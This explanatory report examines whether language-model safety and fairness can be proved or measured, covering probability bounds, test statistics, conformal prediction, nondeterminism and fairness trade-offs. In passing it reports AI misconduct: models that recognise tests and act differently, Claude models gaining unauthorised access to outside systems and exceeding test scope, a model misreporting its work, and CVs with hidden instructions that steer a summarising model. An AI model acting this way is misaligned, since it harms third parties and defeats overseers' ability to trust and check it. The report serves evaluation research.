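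Wadhwa and colleagues compared BEAVER with a program that draws random responses and adds up the probabilities of the distinct ones. With the same budget, BEAVER proved 1.2 times as many secure-code prompts risky and 7.6 times as many toxicity prompts. Random sampling wastes effort because it keeps drawing the same likely responses and generates each one in full every time. But the comparison requires sampling to reach certainty, as BEAVER does. On three of the models, at most 39% of the probability on the average toxicity prompt went to acceptable text. A tester who accepts 95% confidence could often use a few dozen samples to show that acceptable text gets less than 90% of the probability on such a prompt.

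The tests also show that BEAVER is better at proving failure than safety. A prompt it labels "safe" may still produce a violation up to 10% of the time, which few employers would accept. Certifying that a prompt is safe 99% of the time would require the unresolved probability to fall below 1%. For Qwen3-4B on secure code, the unresolved probability averaged about 25% at the tolerance used in the main tests. Making the tolerance ten times stricter reduced the average to 15% but took about five times as many model runs.

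A model's final answer needs to be checked even if its reasoning has been. Wadhwa and colleagues also tested a model that reasons in writing before it answers. The code it drafted in its reasoning passed the oracle in 164 cases, but the final answer was risky in 80 of them. In the cases they inspected, the draft had stopped before the insecure line.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, by Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (July 2026), looks for much rarer failures. Their program searches the same kind of tree, but favours branches on which the model's internal state resembles its state during known harmful responses. Each harmful text it finds raises the proved minimum for the chance of harm. In one test, they asked Llama 3.2 3B for the ingredients of an explosive. Ordinary sampling with a budget of 1,000 tokens found no harmful response, so the chance was between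 zero and about 5%, with 95% confidence. With the same budget, the search proved that the chance was at least 4 in 10 million.

That proves the model can fail, but a customer usually wants to know that the chance of failure is below some limit. For that, Nazeri and colleagues offer only the statistical estimate from sampling. Wadhwa and colleagues built their own version of this search and ran it on 50 prompts per task. It found fewer risky prompts than BEAVER did and could not certify any as safe. However, the search was designed for rare violations, and violations were common on many of those prompts.

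BEAVER has considerable limits, as Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge. It needs the model's next-token probabilities, so a customer who reaches a model only through a company's servers cannot use it. Its bounds apply only to one set of weights, the prompts tested, a fixed automatic judge and a temperature of 1. The tests capped responses at 32 tokens, about one sentence, or at 16 in a separate test for leaked email addresses.

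Longer texts are much harder to bound. Suppose an employer wants bounds for a 100-token summary in which no token ever has a probability above 90%. After 66 tokens, every possible text has a probability of at most 0.9⁶⁶, or about 0.00096. A search with a tolerance of 0.001 would stop by then without finishing any summary. The bounds would still be 0 and 1 unless some openings were already certain to fail.

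A developer can also combine proved bounds with statistics. Wadhwa and colleagues drew their 300 prompts at random from a larger set, so they could conclude with 95% confidence that at least 27% of the hostile code prompts in that set are risky for every model. Other researchers have produced statistical certificates about bias. Differential privacy limits how much any one training record can change a model.

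### Guarantees about consequences

All these bounds concern text, but the harm usually happens later, when somebody acts on the text. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), sets out a research programme for proving that a system's effects are acceptable. In this programme, a safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable, and a world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A verifier produces an auditable proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. A proved upper limit on the probability of a violation also counts as a guarantee. If no proof is available, an estimate that approaches such a limit as computing time increases counts too.

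Dalrymple and colleagues think testing alone is too weak a basis for high confidence, partly because conditions change. A self-driving car that has completed a million miles safely may become less safe once other drivers learn to drive more aggressively around it. They compare AI with bridges, about a quarter of which collapsed within a decade if built in the 1870s. Better engineering theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

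The employer's case shows how hard the programme's requirements are to meet. A specification might limit the chance that a qualified candidate loses an interview because of their name. The world model would then have to predict how recruiters react when a summary says "capable" instead of "skilled", and nobody has a reliable mathematical model of that.

Critics focus on this point. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that the framework only moves the problem, because developers must now show that the world model matches the real world closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather study the threats directly. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, written by a co-author of the 2024 paper, ranks this talk as one of the two most substantive criticisms. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a later review of 163 works, supports the concern. It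 concludes that accurate predictions do not by themselves make a world model safe to rely on, since errors in observation, memory or planning can still lead to dangerous decisions.

Dalrymple and colleagues' partial answer is that a world model should err on the side of caution where feasible. If it allows for every outcome that could happen, a proof based on it remains valid even though the model is imprecise. This may work for a machine that obeys known physical laws. A model of recruiters that allowed for any reaction to any wording would also be safe to rely on, but almost no summary would pass a check based on it.

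Since 2024, progress has been clearest on the verifier. AI systems can now write proofs millions of lines long, and Lean's new checkers make those proofs easier to trust. Work on world models is less advanced. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn models that can be formally analyzed, and cites early work in which researchers could measure how far a learned model departs from its environment. The proposal is still a research plan.

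Better proof tools still help least with writing the specification. An AI system has rewritten zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file restores the original. That requirement fits on one line and every user of the library would agree with it, but there is no comparable one-line requirement for a fair summary.

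## The case that measured reliability is enough

An employer hires a recruiter without proof that the recruiter will treat every applicant fairly. The employer checks references, reviews the first few months of work and steps in when something goes wrong. Doctors prescribe medicines that caused side effects in some trial patients, and airlines decide when to replace engine parts partly by how long earlier parts lasted. On this view, a model should not have to meet a stricter standard. If it makes fewer errors than the person who would otherwise do the work, refusing to use it for lack of proof leaves applicants worse off.

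The impossibility theorems do not contradict this, since they set no minimum on how often a guard errs. Amer and colleagues accept that measured error rates can matter greatly in deciding whether to deploy a system. Measurement also avoids the problem that defeats most proofs, because it needs no definition of "fair" that a program can check. Experienced recruiters can read two summaries of the same CV under different names and judge whether the differences between the summaries would affect an applicant's chances.

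### What a clean test record establishes

Suppose a tester draws n cases at random from real use, a person checks each output, and none of them fails. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester then finds the rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the failure rate were higher than 3/n, the test would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time, so the tester can be 95% confident that the rate is at most 3/n. Nazeri and colleagues use a two-sided version, which divides the 5% between a lower and an upper limit. When a test produces no failures, the upper limit in this version is about 3.7/n.

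| Clean tests | Highest failure rate still possible | Failures a day at a million outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true failure rate may be far below the limit, but the tests cannot show it. A model that fails once in 5,000 cases would pass all 3,000 tests more often than not. The limit can still be calculated if the model fails a few tests. With n tests, one failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n and two raise it to about 6.3/n, so two failures in 3,000 tests give a limit of roughly 0.2%.

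An employer with a few hundred applicants can gather this kind of evidence, since a recruiter could check 300 summaries in a few days. A company that produces a million summaries a day would need about three million clean tests to show a failure rate below one in a million, so it would have to use an automatic judge. If the judge catches only half of the bad outputs, the upper limit on the failure rate after n clean tests doubles from 3/n to 6/n. The company would therefore have to measure separately how many bad outputs the judge misses.

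The tests must also be independent. A tester who runs 30 CVs 100 times each has 3,000 outputs but only 30 applicants. If the model fails every time on certain CVs, a test with no failures shows only that such CVs make up less than about 10% of all CVs.

Aviation regulators aim to keep catastrophic failures of a system below about one in a billion flight hours. Nobody tests a design for three billion hours to confirm that rate. Engineers instead calculate it from the measured failure rates of parts that back each other up. If two units each fail once in 10,000 hours, and fail independently, both will fail in the same hour about once in 100 million hours. A developer who uses a second model to check the first can't simply multiply their error rates, because both may have learned the same mistake from similar training text.

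The comparison with human staff also weakens as more companies use the same model. A prejudiced recruiter harms the applicants whose CVs they read, while a model with the same fault can harm applicants at every company that uses it.

### Turning measured errors into a coverage guarantee

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses errors on past cases to give a guarantee about the next one. It is easiest to apply when each case has a known right answer. For example, a model might read each job application and give a probability for each of eight departments that could handle it. The method then works as follows:

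1. Collect 999 past applications for which a recruiter has recorded the right department. These are the calibration cases.
2. Give each one a score, equal to one minus the probability that the model gave to the right department. A high score means that the model did badly.
3. Sort the scores and take the 900th smallest as the cut-off. Suppose it is 0.8.
4. For a new application, list every department to which the model gives a probability of at least 20%, because those are the departments with a score of 0.8 or less.

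If the new application resembles the old ones, the list will include the right department at least 90% of the time. With the new application there are 1,000 scores. Its score is equally likely to have any rank among them, so it has a 90% chance of being one of the lowest 900. In general, with n calibration cases and a target coverage of c, the cut-off is the score with rank c × (n + 1), rounded up.

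This argument holds regardless of how the model works or how good it is. A poor model produces longer lists. If the list has only one department, the employer can forward the application automatically; otherwise, the employer can ask a person to decide.

Free text takes more work. A developer can split each summary into separate claims, score each claim for confidence, and have software delete those below a cut-off. With a suitable cut-off, at least 90% of the shortened summaries will contain no false claim. To set the cut-off, people must first mark the claims in a set of calibration summaries as true or false, and a strict cut-off may delete most of a summary. Higher targets also need more calibration summaries. A target of 99.9% requires at least 999, and with exactly 999 the cut-off is the worst score in the set.

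The guarantee depends on future cases resembling the calibration cases. The exact condition, called exchangeability, is that any ordering of the old and new cases would have been equally likely. An employer that calibrates on applications from accountants and then advertises for nurses breaks this condition, and the 90% guarantee no longer holds.

### Groups that an average can hide

Even when the condition holds, the 90% is an average over all applicants. If coverage is 94% for nine in ten applicants and 54% for the rest, the overall figure is still 90% (0.9 × 94 + 0.1 × 54 = 90). Applicants in the smaller group would get a list without the right department nearly eight times as often as everyone else, and the employer would still have met its target.

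The employer can fix this by calibrating separately for each group. That requires knowing which group each applicant belongs to, and many employers do not have that information or are not allowed to use it this way. It also requires enough past cases from every group. The 3/n limit applies within each group too. A group that makes up 1% of applicants will supply about 30 of 3,000 randomly drawn tests, so even if none of the tests fail, its members could still face a failure rate of nearly 10%.

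A tester can instead draw 3,000 cases from that group alone, but only after someone has thought to test that group. The model might do badly only with older applicants who trained abroad, a combination no one chose to test. A separate guarantee for each applicant would need many past cases like theirs, and most CVs are unique.

### When test results stop applying

A measured rate applies to the conditions of the test and may not hold under others. In one example from Nazeri and colleagues, a model gave four harmful responses to a prompt at a temperature of 1.0 and none to the same prompt at 0.7. A tester who used the lower setting would have seen no harmful responses, but that result would be weak evidence about a product running at the higher one. New instructions, a new group of users or an update to the model can also change the rate.

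Sometimes a test is harsher than ordinary use. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. If the runs were independent, the failure rate in that test was between about 10% and 36%, with 95% confidence. But the institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general-release models were off. The result proves that the model can behave this way but doesn't estimate how often customers would see it.

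A more serious problem arises if a model can tell it is being tested. A model like the one Santos-Grueiro trained could pass any number of tests it recognised and still fail often in use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges as limitations that the company's models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) adds that it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught models to do well on the published alignment benchmarks, the standard tests of whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

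Testers can avoid some of this by examining records of what a model has done, but then they have to find the failures. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the cases. That search missed a set of transcripts of runs with internet access, which the company discovered only while gathering records for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

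Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, mostly from tests and training. An automatic scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four cases, and it found no others that were as serious. This is reassuring, but a search that catches only half of such cases would find all four about 6% of the time, and Anthropic already knew of these four when it began.

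### People who look for failures

Random testing assumes that the next case is drawn like the earlier ones, whereas an attacker chooses it. Amer and colleagues express the consequence as an inequality:

expected loss per use ≥ α × σ × λ

Here α is the probability that a given use comes from an attacker, σ is the probability that the attacker then gets a forbidden output past the guard, and λ is the smallest loss such an output causes. The inequality assumes that no use has a negative loss, so benefits from other uses cannot offset the damage.

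Suppose one use in 10,000 comes from an attacker, half of the attacks succeed, and each leaked file costs the employer at least £10,000. The expected loss is then at least 50p per use, or £500,000 over a million uses. Improving the guard's error rate on ordinary prompts would not reduce this minimum, because the calculation does not include that rate.

Attackers can also try repeatedly. A system that passes 3,000 tests without a failure could still have a failure rate as high as 0.1%. At that rate, an attacker who makes 3,000 independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

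Developers estimate σ by paying people to attack the system, but the estimate applies only to those people and the methods they tried. Amer and colleagues note that the guard may still have gaps even if a particular attacker never succeeds. An employer who uses a model to summarise CVs also faces attackers, since an applicant can hide an instruction in white text that tells the model to praise the candidate. A sample of last year's CVs may contain no example of this trick.

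### How developers decide on releases

Test results already determine whether some models reach the public. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. The Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, who said the model fell short in "staying within scope and authorization" and in how it reported its work to users. Jain's statement included no failure rate or numerical threshold.

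Tests suit this kind of decision because rejecting a model takes far less evidence than clearing it. Three failures in 100 tests are enough to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is above 0.8%, while showing that it is below 0.1% takes 3,000 tests without a failure. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but objects that a private company should not make it.

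Clearing a model is harder, as outside reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report show. Anthropic argues in the report that there is little risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed as a best guess, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, but did not think the report's evidence was strong enough to rule out misalignment with confidence. Their review was fairly light and based only on the internal version of the report, and they did not have the access that Anthropic later announced for independent evaluators. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing.

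If safety depends on a model's abilities being limited, testers need to know the limits, which are becoming harder to measure. In June, METR (2026) ran 38 of its hardest software tasks on Claude Mythos 5 and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do, because it would have needed more hard tasks. For the next version, Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and ran only a few tests itself.

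Outsiders often can't check the evidence either. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of the models causing a catastrophe by automating AI research was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors.

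These reviews concern disasters that must not happen even once, where a failure rate from a few thousand tests is least useful. A poor CV summary does much less harm, and a recruiter can correct it if somebody notices. Amer and colleagues recommend that anyone who accepts a certain rate of error also decide who will review the cases that go wrong. An employer could have a recruiter compare 300 randomly chosen summaries with the original CVs after every model update, and let rejected applicants ask a person to reread their CVs.

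## Whether repeatable outputs would solve the problem

Engineers can now remove almost all of the randomness from a model's outputs while slowing the model only modestly. A model that always repeats itself is easier to investigate and test, but it can still be wrong or unfair, and its answer to one prompt does not guarantee how it will answer another. Randomness is still a common explanation for the missing guarantee, on the view that nobody can vouch for software that draws each word by chance. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) applies this view to decisions such as how to allocate capital. It argues that a system that works by sampling is the wrong basis for these decisions because they need an answer that will be the same tomorrow and that an outsider can reconstruct.

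### Why answers vary at a temperature of zero

Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw, but answers still vary because computers round numbers, which makes a total depend on the order of addition. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. In an extreme case from *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different totals.

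The order in which a chip adds numbers varies because a server processes requests from many users together, in a batch. In a large batch, each of the chip's cores can add up a whole list of numbers by itself. In a small one, some cores would sit idle, so the software splits each list among several cores and then combines their subtotals. The arithmetic behind an employer's CV summary therefore depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment. Many people assume that the order varies because the cores finish their work unpredictably, but when Thinking Machines Lab ran one large multiplication 1,000 times on the same chip, the results were identical to the last digit.

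The resulting errors are tiny and usually don't change the output. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where they would matter, in which the next word of a recipe is "eggs" with a probability of 0.500 or "butter" with 0.499. A small error can make "butter" the more likely word, and the rest of the text may then differ too, because the model generates each word from the text before it.

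Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect by giving Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero. The answers, each 1,000 tokens long, came in 80 versions, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All the answers matched for the first 102 tokens, up to the date of Feynman's birth. At the 103rd token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". The company then replaced the model's kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on the chip, with versions that add in the same order whatever the batch size, a property called batch invariance. With the new kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

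Both birthplaces are correct, but the variation is not always harmless. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, found that changing only the load on a server altered the answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems (2.5%). Answers can vary even when a server handles one request at a time. Servers often store their work on the opening of a prompt and reuse it later, and *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) points out that this changes how many tokens they process in one pass.

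Making outputs repeatable slows a server down. In a test by Thinking Machines Lab with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with ordinary kernels and 55 seconds with batch-invariant ones, or 42 after the company improved one kernel. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request for a repeatable answer could cut the output of a whole batch by 56%, and suggests that this may be why companies mostly kept such modes for debugging and verification. The slowdown has since shrunk. Xin and colleagues' system, Detent, keeps the fast kernels and fixes only the choices that depend on the batch. It took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as a standard server, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the existing repeatable modes.

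A model can be repeatable at temperatures above zero. Its "random" draws come from a formula that starts from a number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same draws. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference*, the documentation of a program for running models on servers, states that the program's repeatable mode also works with random sampling.

### The same wrong answer every time

Riasat (2026), in *When Stability Fails*, gave three models a table of gene statistics and asked for the top 20 genes under a stated rule. Ordinary software could work out the correct list. Riasat ran each prompt ten times and measured the overlap between lists as the number of genes on both lists divided by the number on at least one. In a closely related task, Riasat also compared each model's lists under two similar wordings.

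| Model | Overlap between repeated runs | Overlap with the correct list | Overlap between two wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

All three models repeated their answers exactly, but only one was right. Claude was the most consistent of the three, yet its list shared no genes with the correct one. Gemini's answer changed almost completely with the wording. Some change may have been reasonable, since one wording stressed statistical significance and the other stressed effect size. The study used a single dataset and models that are now about a year old, but one such case is enough to show that repeatability does not imply correctness.

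A temperature of zero can also make bias worse. Suppose a model gives "strong" a probability of 51% and "adequate" 49% for a CV under one name, and the reverse for the same CV under another. With random draws, the model calls candidates with either name "strong" about half the time. At a temperature of zero, it always calls the first candidate "strong" and the second "adequate". Sampling with a fixed seed could avoid this, because most seeds would give both candidates the same word.

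### A changed word is a new prompt

Repeatability applies only when prompts contain exactly the same text. If an applicant writes "led a team" instead of "managed a team", the model computes new scores for every later token, so the summary may change.

*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) tested whether rewording a complaint changes a model's decision, using 1,000 complaints by US consumers about financial companies. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini each rewrote every complaint in 36 styles, imitating writers of different ages, places, education and social status, with instructions to keep every fact. Each model then decided, for its own rewrites, whether the customer should receive money. GPT-4o-mini, run at a temperature of zero, gave two versions of the same complaint different decisions 3.8% of the time, and GPT-5-mini did so 6.3% of the time. For nearly 23% of the complaints, GPT-5-mini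 awarded money in some styles and refused it in others.

Because some rewrites altered a fact, Priest had two other models check the rewrites of 40 complaints and dropped every version that either model flagged. GPT-4o-mini's rate of disagreement on these complaints fell only from 5.0% to 4.7%. Part of the disagreement may be ordinary variation between runs, since GPT-4o-mini changed its choice among three remedies in 2.8% of cases when Priest resubmitted identical texts. Priest could separate the causes for a third system, Jev, which returns a probability for each remedy. Variation between runs and the order of the options together accounted for about 12% of the variance among versions of a complaint, and most of the rest came from the rewriting.

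Typing errors can also make a model less accurate. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the questions in six multiple-choice tests without changing the correct answers. The most damaging changes to individual words, such as typos or extra spaces, lowered accuracy by an average of 6.5 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5 at a temperature of zero, and by 9.3 points for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. Paraphrases lowered it by only 0.4 points for Claude and 5.7 for GPT-5. Claude was more accurate when it reasoned in writing before answering, but such errors still lowered its accuracy by 2.4 points, compared with 2.8 without the reasoning.

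Rigid grading has exaggerated some of these effects. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) asked models the same questions using 12 prompt templates. Gemma-2's accuracy on a science test ranged from 25% to 90% when a program accepted answers only in the expected form, but was almost constant when a second model judged their meaning. Hua and colleagues conclude that much of the reported sensitivity to wording is an artifact of grading. That holds for average scores, but people who graded the answers by hand found that only 73% of questions had the same result, right or wrong, under all 12 templates. A stable average may satisfy an employer, but the wording of the prompt could still affect whether a particular applicant's summary is accurate.

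Many changes of wording make no difference. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) reworded the instructions for a simulated hiring task and found no effect on how five recent models rated Black applicants relative to white ones. Being listed first, however, improved a candidate's rank by about 0.11 places in a list of four. Vohra and Ravikiran warn that an audit certifies only the interface and wording it tests.

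An employer could try to remove differences in style by having a model first rewrite every text in plain language. When Priest tested this on complaints, rewriting cut GPT-4o-mini's gap between college-educated and less educated styles by 94%, but it did not make decisions about individual complaints detectably more consistent. For Jev, rewriting reversed two of the gaps between groups. The rewritten text still depends on the original wording, so rewriting does not turn different wordings of the same content into a single prompt.

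The employer also cannot test every wording. If 20 words in a CV each have four equally good alternatives, the CV has 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, possible versions.

### Taking a vote

An employer without access to a repeatable model can run the same prompt several times and take the most common answer. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time about whether a candidate meets the requirements, and that the runs are independent. The majority answer is then right 89.6% of the time with three runs and 98.8% of the time with eleven.

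Voting makes a yes-or-no decision less accurate when the model is usually wrong. If it is right only 40% of the time about a particular candidate, a majority of eleven runs is right about 25% of the time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a vote can succeed even when most answers are wrong, if the wrong answers differ from one another. That may happen with a mathematics problem, which can have many wrong answers, but a yes-or-no decision has only one, so all the wrong runs agree.

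Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two Qwen3 models on five tests with reasoning on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on, so a vote among the answers was more likely to confirm an error. But the models were also right more often. The share of questions on which fewer than half the answers were correct fell from about 37% to 14%, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

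Taking the majority verdict from several outputs does little to reduce the effect of a prompt's wording. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two models compared pairs of answers 20 times under each of two equivalent sets of instructions. The majority verdict changed with the instructions in 5 of 20 cases. Priest took a vote across three rewritten styles, and GPT-4o-mini's rate of disagreement fell only from 4.1% to 3.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. Voting also suits short answers better than summaries, because two long texts rarely match exactly.

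### What repeatability is good for

If a rejected applicant complains about a summary, an employer with a repeatable model can run the prompt again, get the same text, and change one detail at a time to find what caused the offending sentence. The employer needs a record of the exact prompt, settings and seed, and access to the same model and software. But providers do not guarantee identical outputs. OpenAI's *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* offers only "mostly deterministic" results, and the AI company Cohere warns that model updates may invalidate a seed.

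Repeatability also makes tests easier to compare. A developer who sees 2.5% of answers change after an update needs to know that the update caused the change, not the load on the server. If a test changes only the name on a CV, any difference in a repeatable model's output must come from the name. A tester should still try an equally small but irrelevant edit, such as changing a hobby, because the output might change just as much.

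Repeatable outputs also help outsiders such as auditors, who can rerun a prompt to check that a company used the model it claims to use. This check may not require perfect repeatability. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) cites an experiment in which more than 98% of tokens matched when researchers regenerated outputs with the same settings.

If outputs were repeatable, two applicants with identical files would get identical treatment, which is a basic requirement of fairness. But real files always differ, at least in the applicant's name. And an applicant whose CV happens to produce a harsh summary would get the same one every time, from every employer that uses the same model, prompt and seed.

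Joshi and colleagues argue against making repeatability the default, partly because testers who see one answer per prompt will miss rare, dangerous ones. That is a good reason not to test only at a temperature of zero, but a tester can run a repeatable model with thousands of different seeds and still reproduce any failure. Joshi and colleagues also correctly note that an attack that works once on a repeatable model will work every time, although repeatability also stops an attacker from resubmitting one prompt until the model reveals someone's address.

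### How much of the problem is randomness

Suppose a vendor supplies a perfectly repeatable model with a fixed seed. For any one prompt, the probability of a bad output is then either zero or one, and a single run shows which. The employer no longer needs a program like BEAVER to bound that probability, so removing randomness solves this part of the problem.

Repeatable outputs would leave the failure rate over many applicants just as uncertain, because that uncertainty comes from which applicants were in the test sample. A promise that the model will never fail would still have to cover every CV that anyone might submit, in every wording. Even for the one prompt the employer has run, somebody has to decide what an unfair summary is before the result can be judged good or bad.

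## Whether a ban on discrimination can be written as a rule a program can check

A program can check a set of yes-or-no decisions for discrimination if somebody supplies each person's group, the right answer for each person and a definition of fairness. Some definitions of fairness conflict, so people have to choose between them. Open-ended text is harder to check, because there is often no decision to count and one model serves thousands of purposes.

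### Three definitions that conflict

Suppose a model picks applicants for interview, and the employer knows which applicants are qualified. One definition of fairness requires equal selection rates, so the model must pick the same share of each group. Another requires equal error rates, so it must wrongly reject the same share of qualified applicants in each group and wrongly pick the same share of unqualified ones. A third requires that the same share of the applicants picked from each group be qualified, so if 80% of the men the model picks are qualified, 80% of the women it picks must be too.

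A dispute over COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, made the conflict well known. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined defendants in Broward County, Florida. Among those who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. The program's developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both sides were right, and that the second fact made some imbalance in the errors unavoidable. The argument rests on one equation:

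FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

In the hiring example, p is the base rate, the share of a group that is qualified. PPV is the precision, the share of picked applicants who are qualified. FNR is the miss rate, the share of qualified applicants the model rejects, and FPR is the false-positive rate, the share of unqualified applicants it picks.

The equation follows from counting. The qualified applicants the model picks make up p × (1 − FNR) of the group. For each of them, the model also picks (1 − PPV) / PPV unqualified applicants on average. Multiplying these two quantities gives the share of the group that is wrongly picked, and dividing that by the unqualified share, 1 − p, gives the false-positive rate.

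If the precision is 0.8 and the miss rate 0.2 in both groups, the last two factors multiply to 0.2. The false-positive rate is then 20% in a group with a base rate of 50% and 5% in a group with a base rate of 20%. The table shows the results for 1,000 applicants in each group if the employer keeps the miss rate at 20% but equalises something other than precision.

| | Applicants picked | Precision | False-positive rate |
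|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (500 qualified) | 500 | 80% | 20% |
| Group B (200 qualified), equal precision | 200 | 80% | 5% |
| Group B, equal error rates | 320 | 50% | 20% |
| Group B, equal selection rates | 500 | 32% | 42.5% |

If the model is equally precise for both groups, an unqualified applicant from group A is four times as likely to get an interview as one from group B. The employer cannot close this gap by changing the miss rate for group B, because even a miss rate of zero would raise that group's false-positive rate to only 6.25%. If the error rates are equal instead, half of the applicants the model picks from group B are unqualified, and a recruiter who learns this has a reason to trust the model's picks from group A more.

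*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores. Unless prediction is perfect or both groups have the same share of qualified people, a score cannot meet three conditions at once: a given score corresponds to the same chance of being qualified in both groups, the average score among qualified people is the same in both groups, and so is the average among unqualified people. A score can come close to meeting all three only if one of those two exceptions comes close to holding. The result applies equally to human judges, so replacing the model with a recruiter would not avoid it.

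In the Broward County data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If COMPAS had had the same precision and miss rate for both groups, this difference alone would have made its false-positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants. The actual gap was wider because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of the black defendants who reoffended.

Mathematics cannot settle which definition to use. Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept, and considers equal selection rates suitable for hiring or university admissions but hard to justify for predicting crime. The data can also be misleading, because "reoffended" in studies of reoffending usually means that the police arrested someone again, and the base rate therefore partly reflects whom the police arrest. Employers have incomplete data, since they never find out how well the applicants they rejected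 would have done the job.

An employer can still pick one definition of fairness and have a program check whether a system meets it. But whenever base rates differ between groups and predictions are imperfect, a critic can show that the system is unfair by another definition.

### When there is no decision to count

A CV summary does not select or reject anyone, and much of what generative models produce never leads to a decision about a person. Xiang (2024), in *Fairness & Privacy in an Age of Generative AI*, distinguishes allocative harm, such as losing a job or a loan, from representational harm, which comes from inaccurate or stereotyped portrayals. Xiang cites a 2023 Bloomberg analysis of image generators, in which only 3% of the pictures of "judges" showed women, although women made up 34% of US judges. More than 80% of the pictures of "inmates" showed people with darker skin.

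A program could count the women in a thousand such pictures, but somebody would have to set the target share. It could be 34%, to match the profession today, or 50%, to match the population, and either figure would be different in another country. A guard that inspects one picture at a time could not enforce the target, because no single picture of a male judge breaks the rule.

Counting also doesn't measure how the pictures portray people. When Xiang asked an image generator for a "judge", it drew a stern figure in a black robe and a white wig. For an "East Asian female judge", it drew a smiling woman in a white robe, with make-up and jewellery, and replaced the classical columns with what looked like sliding doors. Asking for an "East Asian American female judge in Western courtroom" removed only some of the differences. A programmer could write a rule that bans sliding doors, but couldn't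 list every such detail in advance.

Some companies have used much blunter rules. In 2015, Google's image software labelled two Black people as gorillas. Google responded by switching off the software's labels for non-human primates, and they were still off eight years later. A program can enforce a ban on those labels perfectly, but the ban also stops the software from labelling gorillas correctly.

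### One model, many uses

*The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) goes through the existing definitions of fairness one by one and argues that a general-purpose language model cannot satisfy any serious definition across all its uses.

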